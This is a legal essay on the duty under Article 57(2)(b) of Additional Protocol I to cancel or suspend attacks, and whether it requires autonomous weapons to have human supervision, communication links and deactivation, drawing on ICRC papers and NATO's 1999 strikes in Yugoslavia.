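# The duty to cancel or suspend an attack (Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I) and autonomous weapons

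## What Article 57(2)(b) requires of an attacker

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This rule, the duty to cancel for short, is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of who started it. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 for international armed conflicts (broadly, wars between states) and codifies the rules on attacks. Its Article 57 lists the precautions in attack, which are the steps an attacker must take before and during an attack to spare civilians. An "attack" here means an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence.

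The rule suits a bomber crew better than an autonomous weapon system, because the people who see the target from a bomber can usually hold back the bomb. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Activation is the human act that sets the weapon working, and a strike is each later use of force that its sensors trigger. Minutes or hours may pass between the two, and in that time a bus may pull up beside the targeted tank. The operator may have a communication link, a data connection that carries information from the weapon and commands to it. The operator may also have a means of deactivation, which ends the weapon's ability to strike, or the weapon may be able to deactivate itself. Without any of these, it is hard to see who could obey the rule.

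States discuss autonomous weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 parties, which take decisions by consensus. The GGE's running draft of elements for a possible instrument is called the rolling text.

### The triggers and the threshold

Any one of three facts triggers the duty. The first is that the objective is not military. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge on an army's supply route will normally qualify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, also counts combatants, fighters and civilians who directly participate in hostilities as lawful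 targets.

Another trigger is special protection, which the law gives to hospitals and certain cultural property, for example. The last is disproportion. The rule of proportionality allows an attacker to hit a military objective knowing that civilians will suffer, but not if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for this comparison. The ICRC's large survey of state practice, which its legal adviser Jean-Marie Henckaerts summarised in *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (2005), found wide support for the principle but no guidance on how to strike the balance beyond what the treaties give.

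An attacker must already apply all of these tests before deciding to attack, so Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, concedes that the duty to cancel can look completely redundant. He finds it valuable because, in modern armies, the people who plan an attack are often not the people who carry it out. Under the duty, the tests continue to apply after the decision, to whoever learns something the planners did not know.

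An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that, for example, the target is not military. This applies even if the target has not changed, as when the attacker learns that a building has been a clinic all along. On its face, "apparent" requires more than a possibility, but Quéguiner sets a lower threshold in practice. In his example, an aircrew with orders to destroy a command centre notice a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. They must suspend the operation, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. They may not bomb the building unless they receive confirmation that it is a military target.

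The Protocol does not define "cancel" or "suspend", but Quéguiner's example suggests a sensible distinction. Cancelling ends the attack, while suspending pauses it until someone has checked the facts or circumstances improve, as when civilians sheltering under a bridge are given time to leave. Serious doubt would then be enough to suspend an attack, and the attacker would cancel it if the doubt proved justified or could not be resolved. This reading is consistent with Articles 50(1) and 52(3), which presume civilian status in case of doubt.

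The duty in Article 57(2)(b) arises only once a reason to cancel or suspend the attack becomes apparent, but the provision does not itself require the attacker to keep looking for one. Other parts of Article 57 have to fill this gap. Paragraph 1 requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, and Quéguiner argues that this is a legal obligation in its own right, not a preamble. Paragraph 2(a)(i) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target. Quéguiner adds, citing the Spanish jurist Jorge Urbina, that they must update their information if time passes between the plan and the attack.

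"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The negotiators of the 1970s preferred it to "reasonable", which many thought too subjective. The standard depends on the attacker's means. Quéguiner interprets it to mean that no state has to buy the most sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but each must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it.

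### Who has to stop the attack

Article 57(2)(a) binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57(2)(b) provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" but does not specify who must do so. The ICRC's 1973 draft put the duty on "those who launch an attack" and included the words "if possible". The 1977 text omits both phrases. The rule therefore looks wider and stricter, although the deletions alone prove little about what the negotiators intended.

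The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol takes a broad view of who bears the duty. As Quéguiner reports it, the duty applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack and, primarily, to those who execute it. Quéguiner himself goes further, describing a special and personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who acquires new information during an operation. They cannot then rely on superior orders, because orders issued in advance can never be final.

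In a 1982 commentary, Michael Bothe and his co-authors raised a practical objection to this with regard to proportionality. If commanders decide to destroy every bridge over a river to halt an advancing army, the advantage comes only when the last bridge is down. A tank driver who weighs one bridge against the civilians near it is therefore making the wrong comparison. An army also cannot stop mid-operation for its drivers to debate the law. On this view, criminal responsibility for a disproportionate attack would lie with those who gave the orders.

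Quéguiner accepts that the driver cannot judge the whole operation, but does not accept that he may therefore carry on regardless. If the driver sees a crowd of fleeing civilians take refuge under the bridge, he can't assume that the planners allowed for them. He must at least hold fire until they can leave, or ask for his orders to be confirmed. This seems the better view, because assessing proportionality requires both the planners' knowledge of the bridge's military value and the driver's knowledge of who is under it. Suspending the attack allows them to combine this information.

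Several states have tried to limit who bears the duty. Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982 with a reservation that Article 57(2) created obligations only for commanders at battalion or group level and above, and withdrew the reservation in 2005. The United Kingdom's declaration, as given in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, limits the duty to people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". France understands the provision as a duty of due diligence, based on the information available to the person deciding on the attack. About ten other states, including Germany, Canada and Italy, made declarations about the meaning of "feasible" or "military advantage" but did not limit who must act.

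For a piloted aircraft, the British reading is close to common sense, since a gunner who can't reach the radio can't call off the squadron. It has a greater effect on a weapon that nobody can recall, because after launch there may be no one with the authority and practical ability to cancel or suspend the attack, and so no one bound by the duty.

### The treaty rule and the customary rule

States that never joined the Protocol owe a similar duty under customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from the general practice of states. Rule 19 of the ICRC survey, as given by Henckaerts, requires each party to the conflict to "do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack" once the relevant facts become apparent.

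This wording differs from the treaty's in three respects. It names who bears the duty, the party to the conflict, so a state cannot escape responsibility by showing that no individual soldier was at fault. It requires that party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, whereas the treaty requires that the attack be cancelled or suspended. And it does not list the target's special protection as a ground for doing so.

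The omission matters little for a hospital, because a hospital is not ordinarily a military objective and another trigger will apply. It could matter for a dam or a nuclear power station. The Protocol restricts attacks on these even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. Henckaerts considers it unclear whether those restrictions have become customary law, but he does find a customary requirement to take particular care.

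In most cases, "shall be cancelled" and "everything feasible" lead to similar results. Few lawyers would find a breach where stopping was physically impossible, and the British and French declarations expressly limit the duty in a similar way. The results differ when an attack can't be stopped because of something the attacker chose earlier, such as the weapon. One can judge feasibility at the moment the bus appears, or from the day the commander picked a weapon that would not respond to commands. The claim that the duty requires a communication link depends largely on judging feasibility from the earlier date.

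At the end of 2018, 174 states were parties to the Prot­ocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran and Pakistan were not. Customary rules bind all states regardless of ratification, so an American commander is bound only by custom, while a British commander is bound by the treaty as well. Henckaerts lists Rule 19 as applicable in both international and non-international armed conflicts, so it also covers civil wars and the armed groups that fight them. In the *Kupreškić* judgment of January 2000, a trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) thought that Article 57 now appeared to be part of custom, partly because no state seemed to contest it, including those not party to the Protocol.

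### Two NATO strikes of April 1999

In practice, somebody has to learn the relevant fact, learn it soon enough, and have a way to stop the weapon. Two incidents from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 show how easily one of these conditions can go unmet, even with a human crew over the target. A committee set up by the tribunal's prosecutor examined both in the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000). The committee worked only from documents and relied heavily on NATO press statements. It had to advise only on whether to open a criminal investigation, and conduct can breach Article 57 without being a crime.

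On 12 April an aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge, on what NATO described as a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight, and the bomb cut one of the coaches in half. The crew then dropped another bomb on the bridge, and it also hit the train. The ICTY committee counted at least ten deaths.

The dispute over the first bomb is about how many seconds the crew had to divert it. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, told reporters that the pilot saw a flash of movement with less than a second to go and could no longer divert the weapon. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who made a technical study of the cockpit video, concluded that the crew had considerably longer. There was reason to distrust the video, because a German newspaper reported that NATO had shown it at three times its real speed. *"Collateral Damage"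 or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) reports that NATO's spokesman told Amnesty International that analysts sped up tapes to get through them all. The ICTY committee replied that even on Wenz's figures the person guiding the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds, in a fast aircraft and with other tasks to perform. It found no sufficient basis for an investigation.

That conclusion about the duty to cancel is fair, though seven seconds is sometimes enough. Quéguiner describes another NATO pilot in the same campaign who noticed a church nearby after releasing a weapon at a radar. The pilot steered the weapon into some woods, where it exploded harmlessly. The duty can therefore continue after a weapon is released, provided that the attacker can still control it and learns of the problem in time. Amnesty International separately complained that, before the first bomb was released, an aircraft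 could have flown over the line to check whether a train was coming. That complaint concerns verification under Article 57(2)(a) rather than the duty to cancel.

The crew had the time and means to cancel the second strike. According to Clark, the pilot knew he had hit a train but believed he still had to destroy the bridge, so he circled back and aimed at its far end. Smoke and cloud covered the target, and the train had slid forward. Wenz put the length of the bridge at 50 metres, roughly two or three railway carriages, so the far end was never far from the train. Members of the ICTY committee disagreed on whether the crew had been reckless but agreed that the tribunal should not investigate.

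Amnesty International concluded that the decision to go on appeared to violate Article 57. Despite the smoke, the crew knew that the train was on the bridge, and they should have stopped unless destroying the bridge at that moment was worth the likely deaths. NATO had never argued that it was. Amnesty has the stronger case on the duty to cancel, and the committee's advice doesn't really contradict it, since the committee was considering recklessness and prosecution. Press reports identified the aircraft as an American F-15E. If they were right, the treaty text that Amnesty quoted did not bind the United States, but the customary duty did, and it was plainly feasible to hold back a bomb still attached to the aircraft.

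One could also treat the second bomb as a new attack, with a new decision and a new duty to verify. Whether it counts as a new attack makes little difference for a human crew, but it matters more for an autonomous weapon system, where one activation may lead to several strikes with no human decision in between.

At Djakovica, two days later, the problem was incomplete information. NATO aircraft flying at 15,000 feet or higher attacked vehicles on the roads around the town, believing they belonged to Serb forces who were burning villages. Refugees were among the people travelling in the vehicles. Some 70 to 75 people died and about 100 were injured. The ICTY committee reconstructed the attack as follows.

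| Time (14 April 1999) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 10:30 | A pilot sees burning villages and three dark green vehicles near a freshly burning house |
| About 11:10 | An F-16 bombs the leading vehicle |
| 11:48 | A second F-16 bombs large vehicles near a group of buildings |
| 12:16 | A third aircraft's target, a large convoy south-east of Djakovica, passes verification as a Yugoslav army convoy |
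| 12:19 | The first bombs fall on the large convoy |
| 12:35 to 12:45 | The first F-16 drops three more bombs |
| About 12:40 | Someone raises the doubt that Serb forces do not usually travel in convoys of this size |
| About 13:00 | An order suspends attacks until the target can be verified |

The ICTY committee recommended no investigation, partly because the attack stopped as soon as anyone suspected the presence of civilians. The committee's own chronology does not fully support this, since twenty minutes passed between the doubt about the convoy and the order to stop, and the last bombs may have fallen after the doubt. In NATO's favour, the doubt was at first about the convoy's size and not about civilians, people on the scene reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and the chronology records no bombs after 12:45. But anyone who doubts that a convoy is military already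 suspects that it may be civilian. The finding holds if the delay is measured from when the crews became aware of civilians, but the suspension came late if it is measured from suspicion, the word the committee used.

Quéguiner, following the military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers, gives an account more favourable to NATO. The planners began to have doubts, sent a slower aircraft to look, suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes, and cancelled it on hearing that the convoy was mixed. On this account, they took the steps the duty requires in the right order. The account is consistent with the committee's times if the pause came after 13:00, or if the crews held their fire before any formal order.

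Better information may have been available earlier. NATO acknowledged that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video, but maintained that they looked military to the naked eye from attack altitude. The ICTY committee's account does not establish whether anyone studied the video during the bombing. According to one report, a British Harrier pilot warned the F-16 pilot that the convoy consisted only of tractors and civilians, and the F-16 pilot was then instructed to fire anyway. If true, this would be a clear breach, but the committee found no other source to confirm it. Even on the account more favourable to NATO, Quéguiner considers that the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but may still be liable because they should have had those doubts before the first wave of attacks.

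## The argument for supervision, a communication link and deactivation

The case for requiring supervision, a communication link and a means of deactivation is an inference from the duty to cancel and from the way autonomous weapons work, since Article 57(2)(b) mentions none of them. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) sets it out most fully. The ICRC reissued the paper in March 2026 with an executive summary and small edits.

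### How the argument runs

The argument starts from the premise that the duty binds people. States and armed groups can act only through human beings, so the ICRC holds that human commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgement. Software may carry out technical tasks, such as matching a shape to a stored profile, but a human always decides to launch the weapon. The GGE came close to this view in 2019, when it agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that this principle makes the user responsible but does not settle how far the user may rely on a machine to make the assessment.

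The next premise is that facts can change between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to purely civilian use. If someone activates a weapon while the soldiers are aboard and it strikes after they have left, it hits a civilian object.

The user of an autonomous weapon also does not know in advance what it will strike, or exactly where or when, whereas a pilot ordered to bomb a bridge knows which railway line to check. The weapon strikes whatever matches its target profile, a generalised description such as the shape of a tank. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) illustrates this with a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone, which can circle over an area until its sensors find a target.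 Even if a munition designed to attack radars works as intended, the user won't know which radar it will hit or whether anyone lives nearby.

A user in this position can't establish at activation that every later strike will be lawful, unless the circumstances are very simple. If the duty to cancel still binds the user, the only way to comply is to learn that circumstances have changed and stop the weapon.

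This conclusion depends on two further assumptions. One is that the attack is already under way between activation and strike, because nobody can cancel an attack that has not begun. The Protocol does not specify when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues explain that it could be when the user activates the weapon, when the weapon identifies a possible target, or when it selects that target for a strike. The United States suggested in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all. In the March 2026 edition of its paper, the ICRC argues that each engagement of a target is an attack that begins at activation. It compares this with the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which rules usually applied to attacks take effect when someone lays the mine. The ICRC's view seems right, since activation is the last thing a human has to do for the violence to follow. On the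 opposite view, there would be almost no time in which the duty to cancel could apply.

The other assumption is that the weapon cannot cancel an attack itself. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts treat this as a technical question and see no need for anyone to supervise the weapon after activation if its software can reliably recognise a protected person or object and hold fire as the user intends. The ICRC replies that these judgements depend on context that a target profile cannot capture. For example, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may look much the same to a sensor.

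The technical view is more plausible for some of the duty's triggers than for others. Software might well become able to recognize a red cross on a roof. Proportionality is harder to assess, because it requires an estimate of the military advantage of destroying the target at that moment. That advantage depends on the state of the wider battle, which the weapon's camera can't capture.

### What an operator needs in order to intervene

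In a working paper of the same title (2019), the ICRC gave the GGE a short version of its report on autonomy and robotics, which draws on a meeting with independent experts in June 2018. It lists three things that an operator needs in order to supervise an autonomous system:

- situational awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing and what is around it;
- enough time to intervene;
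- a mechanism for intervening, either a communication link or physical controls.

Physical controls may be enough for a gun on a ship whose operator sits a few metres away. A munition 40 kilometres away needs a communication link, and the ICRC specifies in the full report that the link should be permanent and the operator's awareness continuous. The operator needs to be able to supervise the weapon, communicate with it and deactivate it. If the link carries commands but no pictures, for example, the operator can stop the weapon but cannot see when to do so.

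The ICRC called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for dealing with the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. It also warned that human supervision is "not a panacea", because people supervise machines badly in well-known ways.

Even when the communication link works, an attack that should be stopped may go ahead because of how operators behave. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. An operator who has watched a system identify a hundred tanks correctly will be inclined to accept the next identification, even if the picture looks more like a tractor. Another is loss of situational awareness. People who have had nothing to do for hours stop following what the system is doing, and when an alarm sounds they must first work out what is going on. The ICRC compares this to an airliner, where switching from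 autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know the current situation. It also describes a "moral buffer", where operators shift responsibility to the machine as though it were a legitimate authority.

Supervised air defence systems have already shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them, according to the ICRC, which cites a study of the American Patriot system. The operators had strong reason to stop the attacks, since the people in danger were on their own side.

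Stopping a weapon can also be dangerous. The ICRC notes that an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and neither can a diving munition, which will still land somewhere. Engineers can add fail-safes that deactivate a system when it malfunctions or enters an unfamiliar environment, but these will not necessarily react to civilians walking into a familiar street.

### A timing example

The following example and its figures are invented. A loitering munition detects a military vehicle on a village road, alerts its operator and begins to dive. Fifteen seconds before impact, several civilians come out of a house next to the vehicle. The operator has live video and an abort button.

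| Step | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Sensing: the camera captures the civilians and processes the image | 1 second |
| Transmission: the image reaches the operator | 1 second |
| Human judgement: the operator notices the civilians, understands the danger and decides to abort | 6 seconds |
| Abort command: the signal reaches the munition, which steers away | 2 seconds |
| Total | 10 seconds |

The operator can save the civilians only if

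sensing + transmission + judgement + abort command < time to impact.

Here 1 + 1 + 6 + 2 = 10 seconds, five fewer than the 15 available, so the munition turns away in time.

If the civilians came out six seconds before impact and everything else stayed the same, the abort would take effect four seconds after the explosion. A faster link would not help, because sensing and judgement alone take seven seconds. The prosecutor's committee relied on similar figures when it excused the first bomb on the Grdelica bridge.

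In this example, no human can intervene in the last ten seconds before impact, however long the dive lasts. The ICRC suggested in 2019 that designers could build in an alert and enough time for a human to intervene before the system starts an attack. Such a pause would let the operator look around, notice that the house is inhabited and call off the dive before anyone comes out, though it would not shorten the ten seconds. However, the vehicle may drive away during the pause.

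### The ICRC's position since 2025

In the October 2025 paper, the ICRC turned the conditions for supervision into a requirement for weapon designers. The ICRC said an autonomous weapon needs to allow its user to monitor and assess the circumstances and, where appropriate, to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time, so that the user can cancel or suspend an attack when the law requires it.

For weapons that do not allow this, the ICRC would require an effective mechanism for self-destruction or for self-neutralisation, which makes the weapon inoperable. It would also require a backup self-deactivation feature in case that mechanism fails, the simplest being a battery that runs flat. The weapon must stop working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which the user launched it.

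Older weapons law has precedents for this. In 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless if their users lose control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some munitions from its ban, but only if their submunitions have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features, among other conditions.

Self-destruction protects civilians less than cancellation does. It prevents a munition that found no target from killing someone the following week, but it would not protect the people in the timing example, because the munition is still serving its military purpose when they leave the house.

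The ICRC accepts that a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse does not in itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. It also does not consider instructions issued before an attack sufficient on their own, and a timer's settings are instructions of that kind. A two-hour limit might be adequate over an empty stretch of sea but reckless over a market town.

The position's strongest legal argument concerns the choice of weapon. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The ICRC argues that an attacker therefore cannot use the weapon's limitations as an excuse. If an autonomous weapon strikes too quickly for anyone to intervene, and the attacker could feasibly have used another weapon that allowed intervention and so reduced civilian harm, the rules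 on precautions may require that other weapon, even if it is not autonomous. Where several autonomous weapons are available, the rules may in some circumstances require one that the user can quickly deactivate.

Under this reasoning, feasibility is assessed from the moment the commander chooses the weapon. In the timing example, a commander with two munitions that are identical except that one has a communication link should send that one to the village. A commander who sent the other could not justify the failure to recall it by saying later that recall was impossible.

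### Limits on area, duration and number of strikes

Commanders can also reduce the need to cancel attacks. The ICRC points out that changes in circumstances become more likely, and larger, when the area of operation is larger and the weapon stays active for longer. It therefore recommends treaty limits on where, for how long and on what scale armed forces may use autonomous weapons, and would restrict their use to situations without civilians.

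Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose that a civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre of a district once every ten hours on average. If a munition searches ten square kilometres for five hours, an average of five civilian vehicles will enter its search area. If it searches one square kilometre for half an hour, the average falls to one vehicle in every twenty missions. This hundredfold reduction does not require a communication link.

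A cap on the number of strikes stops the weapon from repeating a mistake down a whole column of vehicles and forces the user to make a fresh assessment before activating another weapon, though it does not make the first mistake any less likely. These limits partly substitute for supervision by keeping the user's original assessment valid for longer, but they can't help when the unlikely vehicle does arrive.

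### Existing supervised weapons

Armed forces already supervise many autonomous weapons. The ICRC cited a 2017 SIPRI survey that found 49 existing systems that met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. They include close-in weapon systems, which defend ships and bases against incoming missiles at short range, and active protection systems, which do the same for tanks and other armoured vehicles. According to the ICRC, users of these systems can intervene to cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. It adds that, with the major exception of mines, almost all autonomous weapons have an operator who supervises them in real time, many are fixed in place, and armed forces use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out.

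This shows that militaries can build autonomous weapons that a human can stop, and that they find them worth having. It is weaker evidence that supervision would work elsewhere. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open water is about the easiest case, because the operator is close by and few civilians are at risk. The ICRC's source for the operators' ability to intervene is also a paper from 2015. In the executive summary it added in 2026, the ICRC says only that humans "often" supervise such weapons, and warns that armed forces are loosening the constraints on where they use them and against what.

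The practice also does not prove a legal duty. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and a navy has other good reasons to supervise a gun, such as preventing it from shooting down the navy's own helicopters.

### A legal duty or a strong reason?

Article 57(2)(b) applies only once a reason to stop has become apparent, so it does not by itself create a duty to have a communication link. Any such duty must come from other parts of Article 57, especially the duty of constant care and the rule on choice of means.

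States and experts disagree about how far these rules go. Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI found that some read the duty of constant care as indirectly requiring the user to supervise the weapon and remain able to cancel its operation. Others reply that the law requires only what is feasible at the time, and that the user meets this standard by assessing the foreseeable effects and considering alternative weapons and tactics. Supporters of this view had not explained whether "at the time" means at activation or when the weapon reaches the target area. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that IHL gives no general answer about the type and degree of human involvement it requires.

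The ICRC's own wording suggests that the duty depends on the circumstances. The ICRC now provides for weapons that nobody can stop, and it argues only that the rules "may" require a different weapon. Its 2021 recommendations, which appear in ICRC (2022), were less flexible. They called for supervision and timely intervention and deactivation, and did not offer self-destruction as an alternative.

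The ICRC says that its recommendations are grounded in existing rules and that a new treaty would settle states' disagreement about what those rules require. Its request for a treaty therefore need not be read as an admission that existing law does not require supervision. No such treaty exists yet, and Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's Review Conference of November 2026 failed to launch negotiations on one.

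The argument therefore establishes a legal duty only in some cases. An attacker who has a working link and sees civilians in time must use it. An attacker who can feasibly choose a weapon with a link should do so if civilians may appear and the link would leave enough time to save them. Failing to do so would probably breach the rule on choice of means. Against a warship far from any civilian traffic, a link is at most a sensible extra. Where civilians are likely but the link would be too slow to help them, adding one does not make the attack lawful, and the attacker has to consider a different weapon, a different time or no attack at all.

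## Whether the duty reaches weapons that cannot be stopped after launch

The main objection to reading Article 57(2)(b) as requiring a communication link or a means of deactivation is that a duty to keep every weapon stoppable until impact would outlaw howitzers, unguided bombs and many missiles. The states that negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s had all of these weapons and kept using them. Armies still fire shells every day that they cannot call back, and no one thinks the duty to cancel makes artillery unlawful. On this view, the duty ends when stopping the attack becomes physically impossible. For an autonomous weapon without a link, that happens at activation, and from then on the weapon is no more unlawful than a shell in the air.

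### The projectile objection

The objection began as a reply to a 2014 proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that wants limits on military robots. The group proposed minimum standards for "meaningful human control" over weapons, including a means of rapidly suspending or aborting an attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, answered that projectile weapons have lacked this since people first threw rocks at each other, and that only modern technology lets commanders redirect or abort some of them in flight. They count even a "fire and forget" missile as under effective control, because a trained operator knows how it will behave and what its limits are.

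Jensen (2020) discusses Article 57(2)(b) in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He writes that some attacks, such as a missile launch or a shot from a field gun, cannot be cancelled once triggered. Until the launch, whoever is targeting must keep applying the law and call off an attack that has become unlawful.

This refutes the claim that every weapon must be stoppable until impact. But the duty should not end at launch for weapons that someone can still steer, like the one the NATO pilot diverted from a church into the woods. It makes more sense to say that the duty lasts as long as anyone can stop the weapon. The objection also doesn't affect the rule on choice of means, which limits artillery too. Under that rule, a commander who has a guided missile available may be prohibited from shelling a gun position next to a market.

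An autonomous weapon also differs from a shell, which usually lands within a minute or two at a place somebody chose. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, contrasts two weapons that home in on radar signals. An aircraft's crew directs the HARM, an American missile, at a target, and its flight is short. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can travel more than 300 miles and search for two and a half hours for radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. Jensen cites up to nine hours for a newer version, the Harpy NG. In that time, civilians can enter an area that was empty at launch.

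Flight time cannot be the only difference, though. Older cruise missiles flew for an hour or more with no link to their operators, and few lawyers objected. Their planners had studied the particular building they were targeting, but the user of a Harpy cannot study its particular target in advance.

Mines are a better precedent for the objection, since a mine has no preselected target and may wait for months. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It notes that armed forces used them with far fewer restrictions than other such weapons, and that the harmful consequences led states to write special treaties to restrict or ban them. A weapon nobody can recall may therefore be lawful, but states did not think the general rules were enough for mines.

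Unlike a rock, an autonomous weapon that fails could also select and strike many wrong targets, as Horowitz and Scharre themselves note.

### When an attack begins and ends

The comparison with shells depends on what counts as one attack and when it begins. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) found these questions unresolved in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a SIPRI study that drew on a workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm. The United States had argued in 2019 that a single firing might be only one part of an attack. Some of the experts replied that every shot is an attack. The ICRC takes a position somewhere between the two, that each engagement is an attack beginning at activation.

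| What counts as an attack | When the duty to cancel applies | What follows if nobody can stop the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Each engagement of a target, counted from activation | From activation until that strike | The user must settle the lawfulness of every possible strike beforehand |
| The whole period of operation | From activation until the weapon stops working | One assessment has to cover all the strikes together |
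| Each strike, counted from when the weapon selects its target or fires | At least during the last seconds; also during the search, if the duty covers planned attacks | Each strike needs a new assessment, which no human can make |

The duty may apply during the search even on the last reading, which looks the most convenient for the user because no attack has begun. Jensen applies the duty to planned attacks, and in ordinary English one can cancel something that has not started. If the strike is the launch, his own rule keeps the duty in force through all nine hours of the search. Bruun and colleagues note that each new attack also requires a new legal assessment and new precautions. If only humans may make that assessment, an autonomous weapon could never strike lawfully. Sari quotes the scholar Jonathan Kwik as saying that this reading essentially rules such weapons out.

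Treating the whole operation as one attack carries the opposite risk. The military advantage of the other nineteen strikes could outweigh the civilian deaths in the second, and news of a problem with one target might not seem reason enough to cancel the whole operation. The British organisation Article 36 has warned that the structure of the law breaks down unless an attack has some boundaries.

The ICRC's reading avoids both problems but requires a great deal of foresight at activation. Sari thinks this is impossible, because nobody can weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage without knowing the actual target and its surroundings. He argues that the rule of proportionality therefore applies only after the weapon has selected a target. He is writing about the duty to verify targets, but his argument also matters for the duty to cancel. If the lawfulness of a strike is still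 undecided after activation, somebody or something must still be able to prevent it. Otherwise, the weapon should be used only where the strike's lawfulness is obvious in advance, such as against warships in an empty stretch of sea.

Under all three readings, a user who leaves a weapon active over a town for hours cannot regard the law as satisfied at the moment of launch. The choice of starting point therefore matters less than one would expect from the diplomatic argument over it.

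### Whether the weapon can cancel its own attack

A second objection is that something must be able to stop the strike, but it need not be a person. Jensen writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence they receive from outside or develop themselves. He calls this at least partly a design requirement, one for states to test when they review a new weapon's legality. This is a large concession, given that he starts from the example of a shell, which has no such capacity.

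How large depends on how one reads Jensen's "either … or". If evidence from the weapon's own sensors is enough, a munition without a communication link can comply. If the weapon must be able to act both on that evidence and on news from outside, it needs a way to receive the news, in most cases a communication link. Jensen doesn't settle this. In his example, from a manual on cyber operations, an operator watches a network while waiting for approval to attack, so it involves a human and comes before launch.

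Jensen argues more broadly that Article 57 requires an analysis, whoever or whatever performs it. The text gives this reading some support, since "shall be cancelled" does not specify who must cancel the attack. He also quotes Paul Ney, then General Counsel of the US Department of Defense, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Ney considered it one useful means of sparing civilians, and thought an autonomous function preferable if it spares them better. According to Bruun and colleagues, Germany has likewise argued that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself.

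This conflicts with the ICRC's premise that legal judgements are for people to make. Sari objects that the user has no particular object to classify when activating the weapon, so either every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim, or machines may do some of the classifying. The ICRC partly answers this by proposing to limit these weapons to targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike, which leaves very little to classify. This works for a warship or a hostile radar, but not for a lorry, which is a military objective only while it is doing something military.

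The ICRC has no reason to object to software that holds fire. The dispute is over whether a user may rely on that software alone, and the answer depends on what the software would have to recognise under each of the duty's three triggers.

For the first trigger, the weapon must detect that the object is not, or is no longer, a military objective. The Harpy already aborts its dive automatically if the radar stops transmitting, but transmission is a poor proxy for the radar's legal status. A silent radar is usually still a military objective, and the Harpy will still dive on a radar that keeps transmitting beside a school. Other weapons recognise targets by appearance. Sari discusses the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb whose maker advertises software that learns the features of a target type. Those features are also only a proxy for the legally relevant facts, since a tank on display outside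 a museum may match the profile perfectly without being a military objective.

Sari makes one good point in the machine's favour here. A machine that withholds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level applies the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt, and fatigue does not make it apply that presumption less consistently. But its confidence depends only on what its programmers designed it to measure, and the museum tank would not lower that confidence.

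The second trigger is special protection, which a weapon could identify by reading emblems or by checking locations against a stored map. NATO forces keep a no-strike list, and a weapon could carry a copy and be programmed not to attack anything on it. But the list may change during an operation. If medics set up a field hospital an hour after activation, a weapon without a communications link will still have the old list. Unless the hospital shows an emblem that the sensors can read, the weapon will have no evidence that it should cancel the attack.

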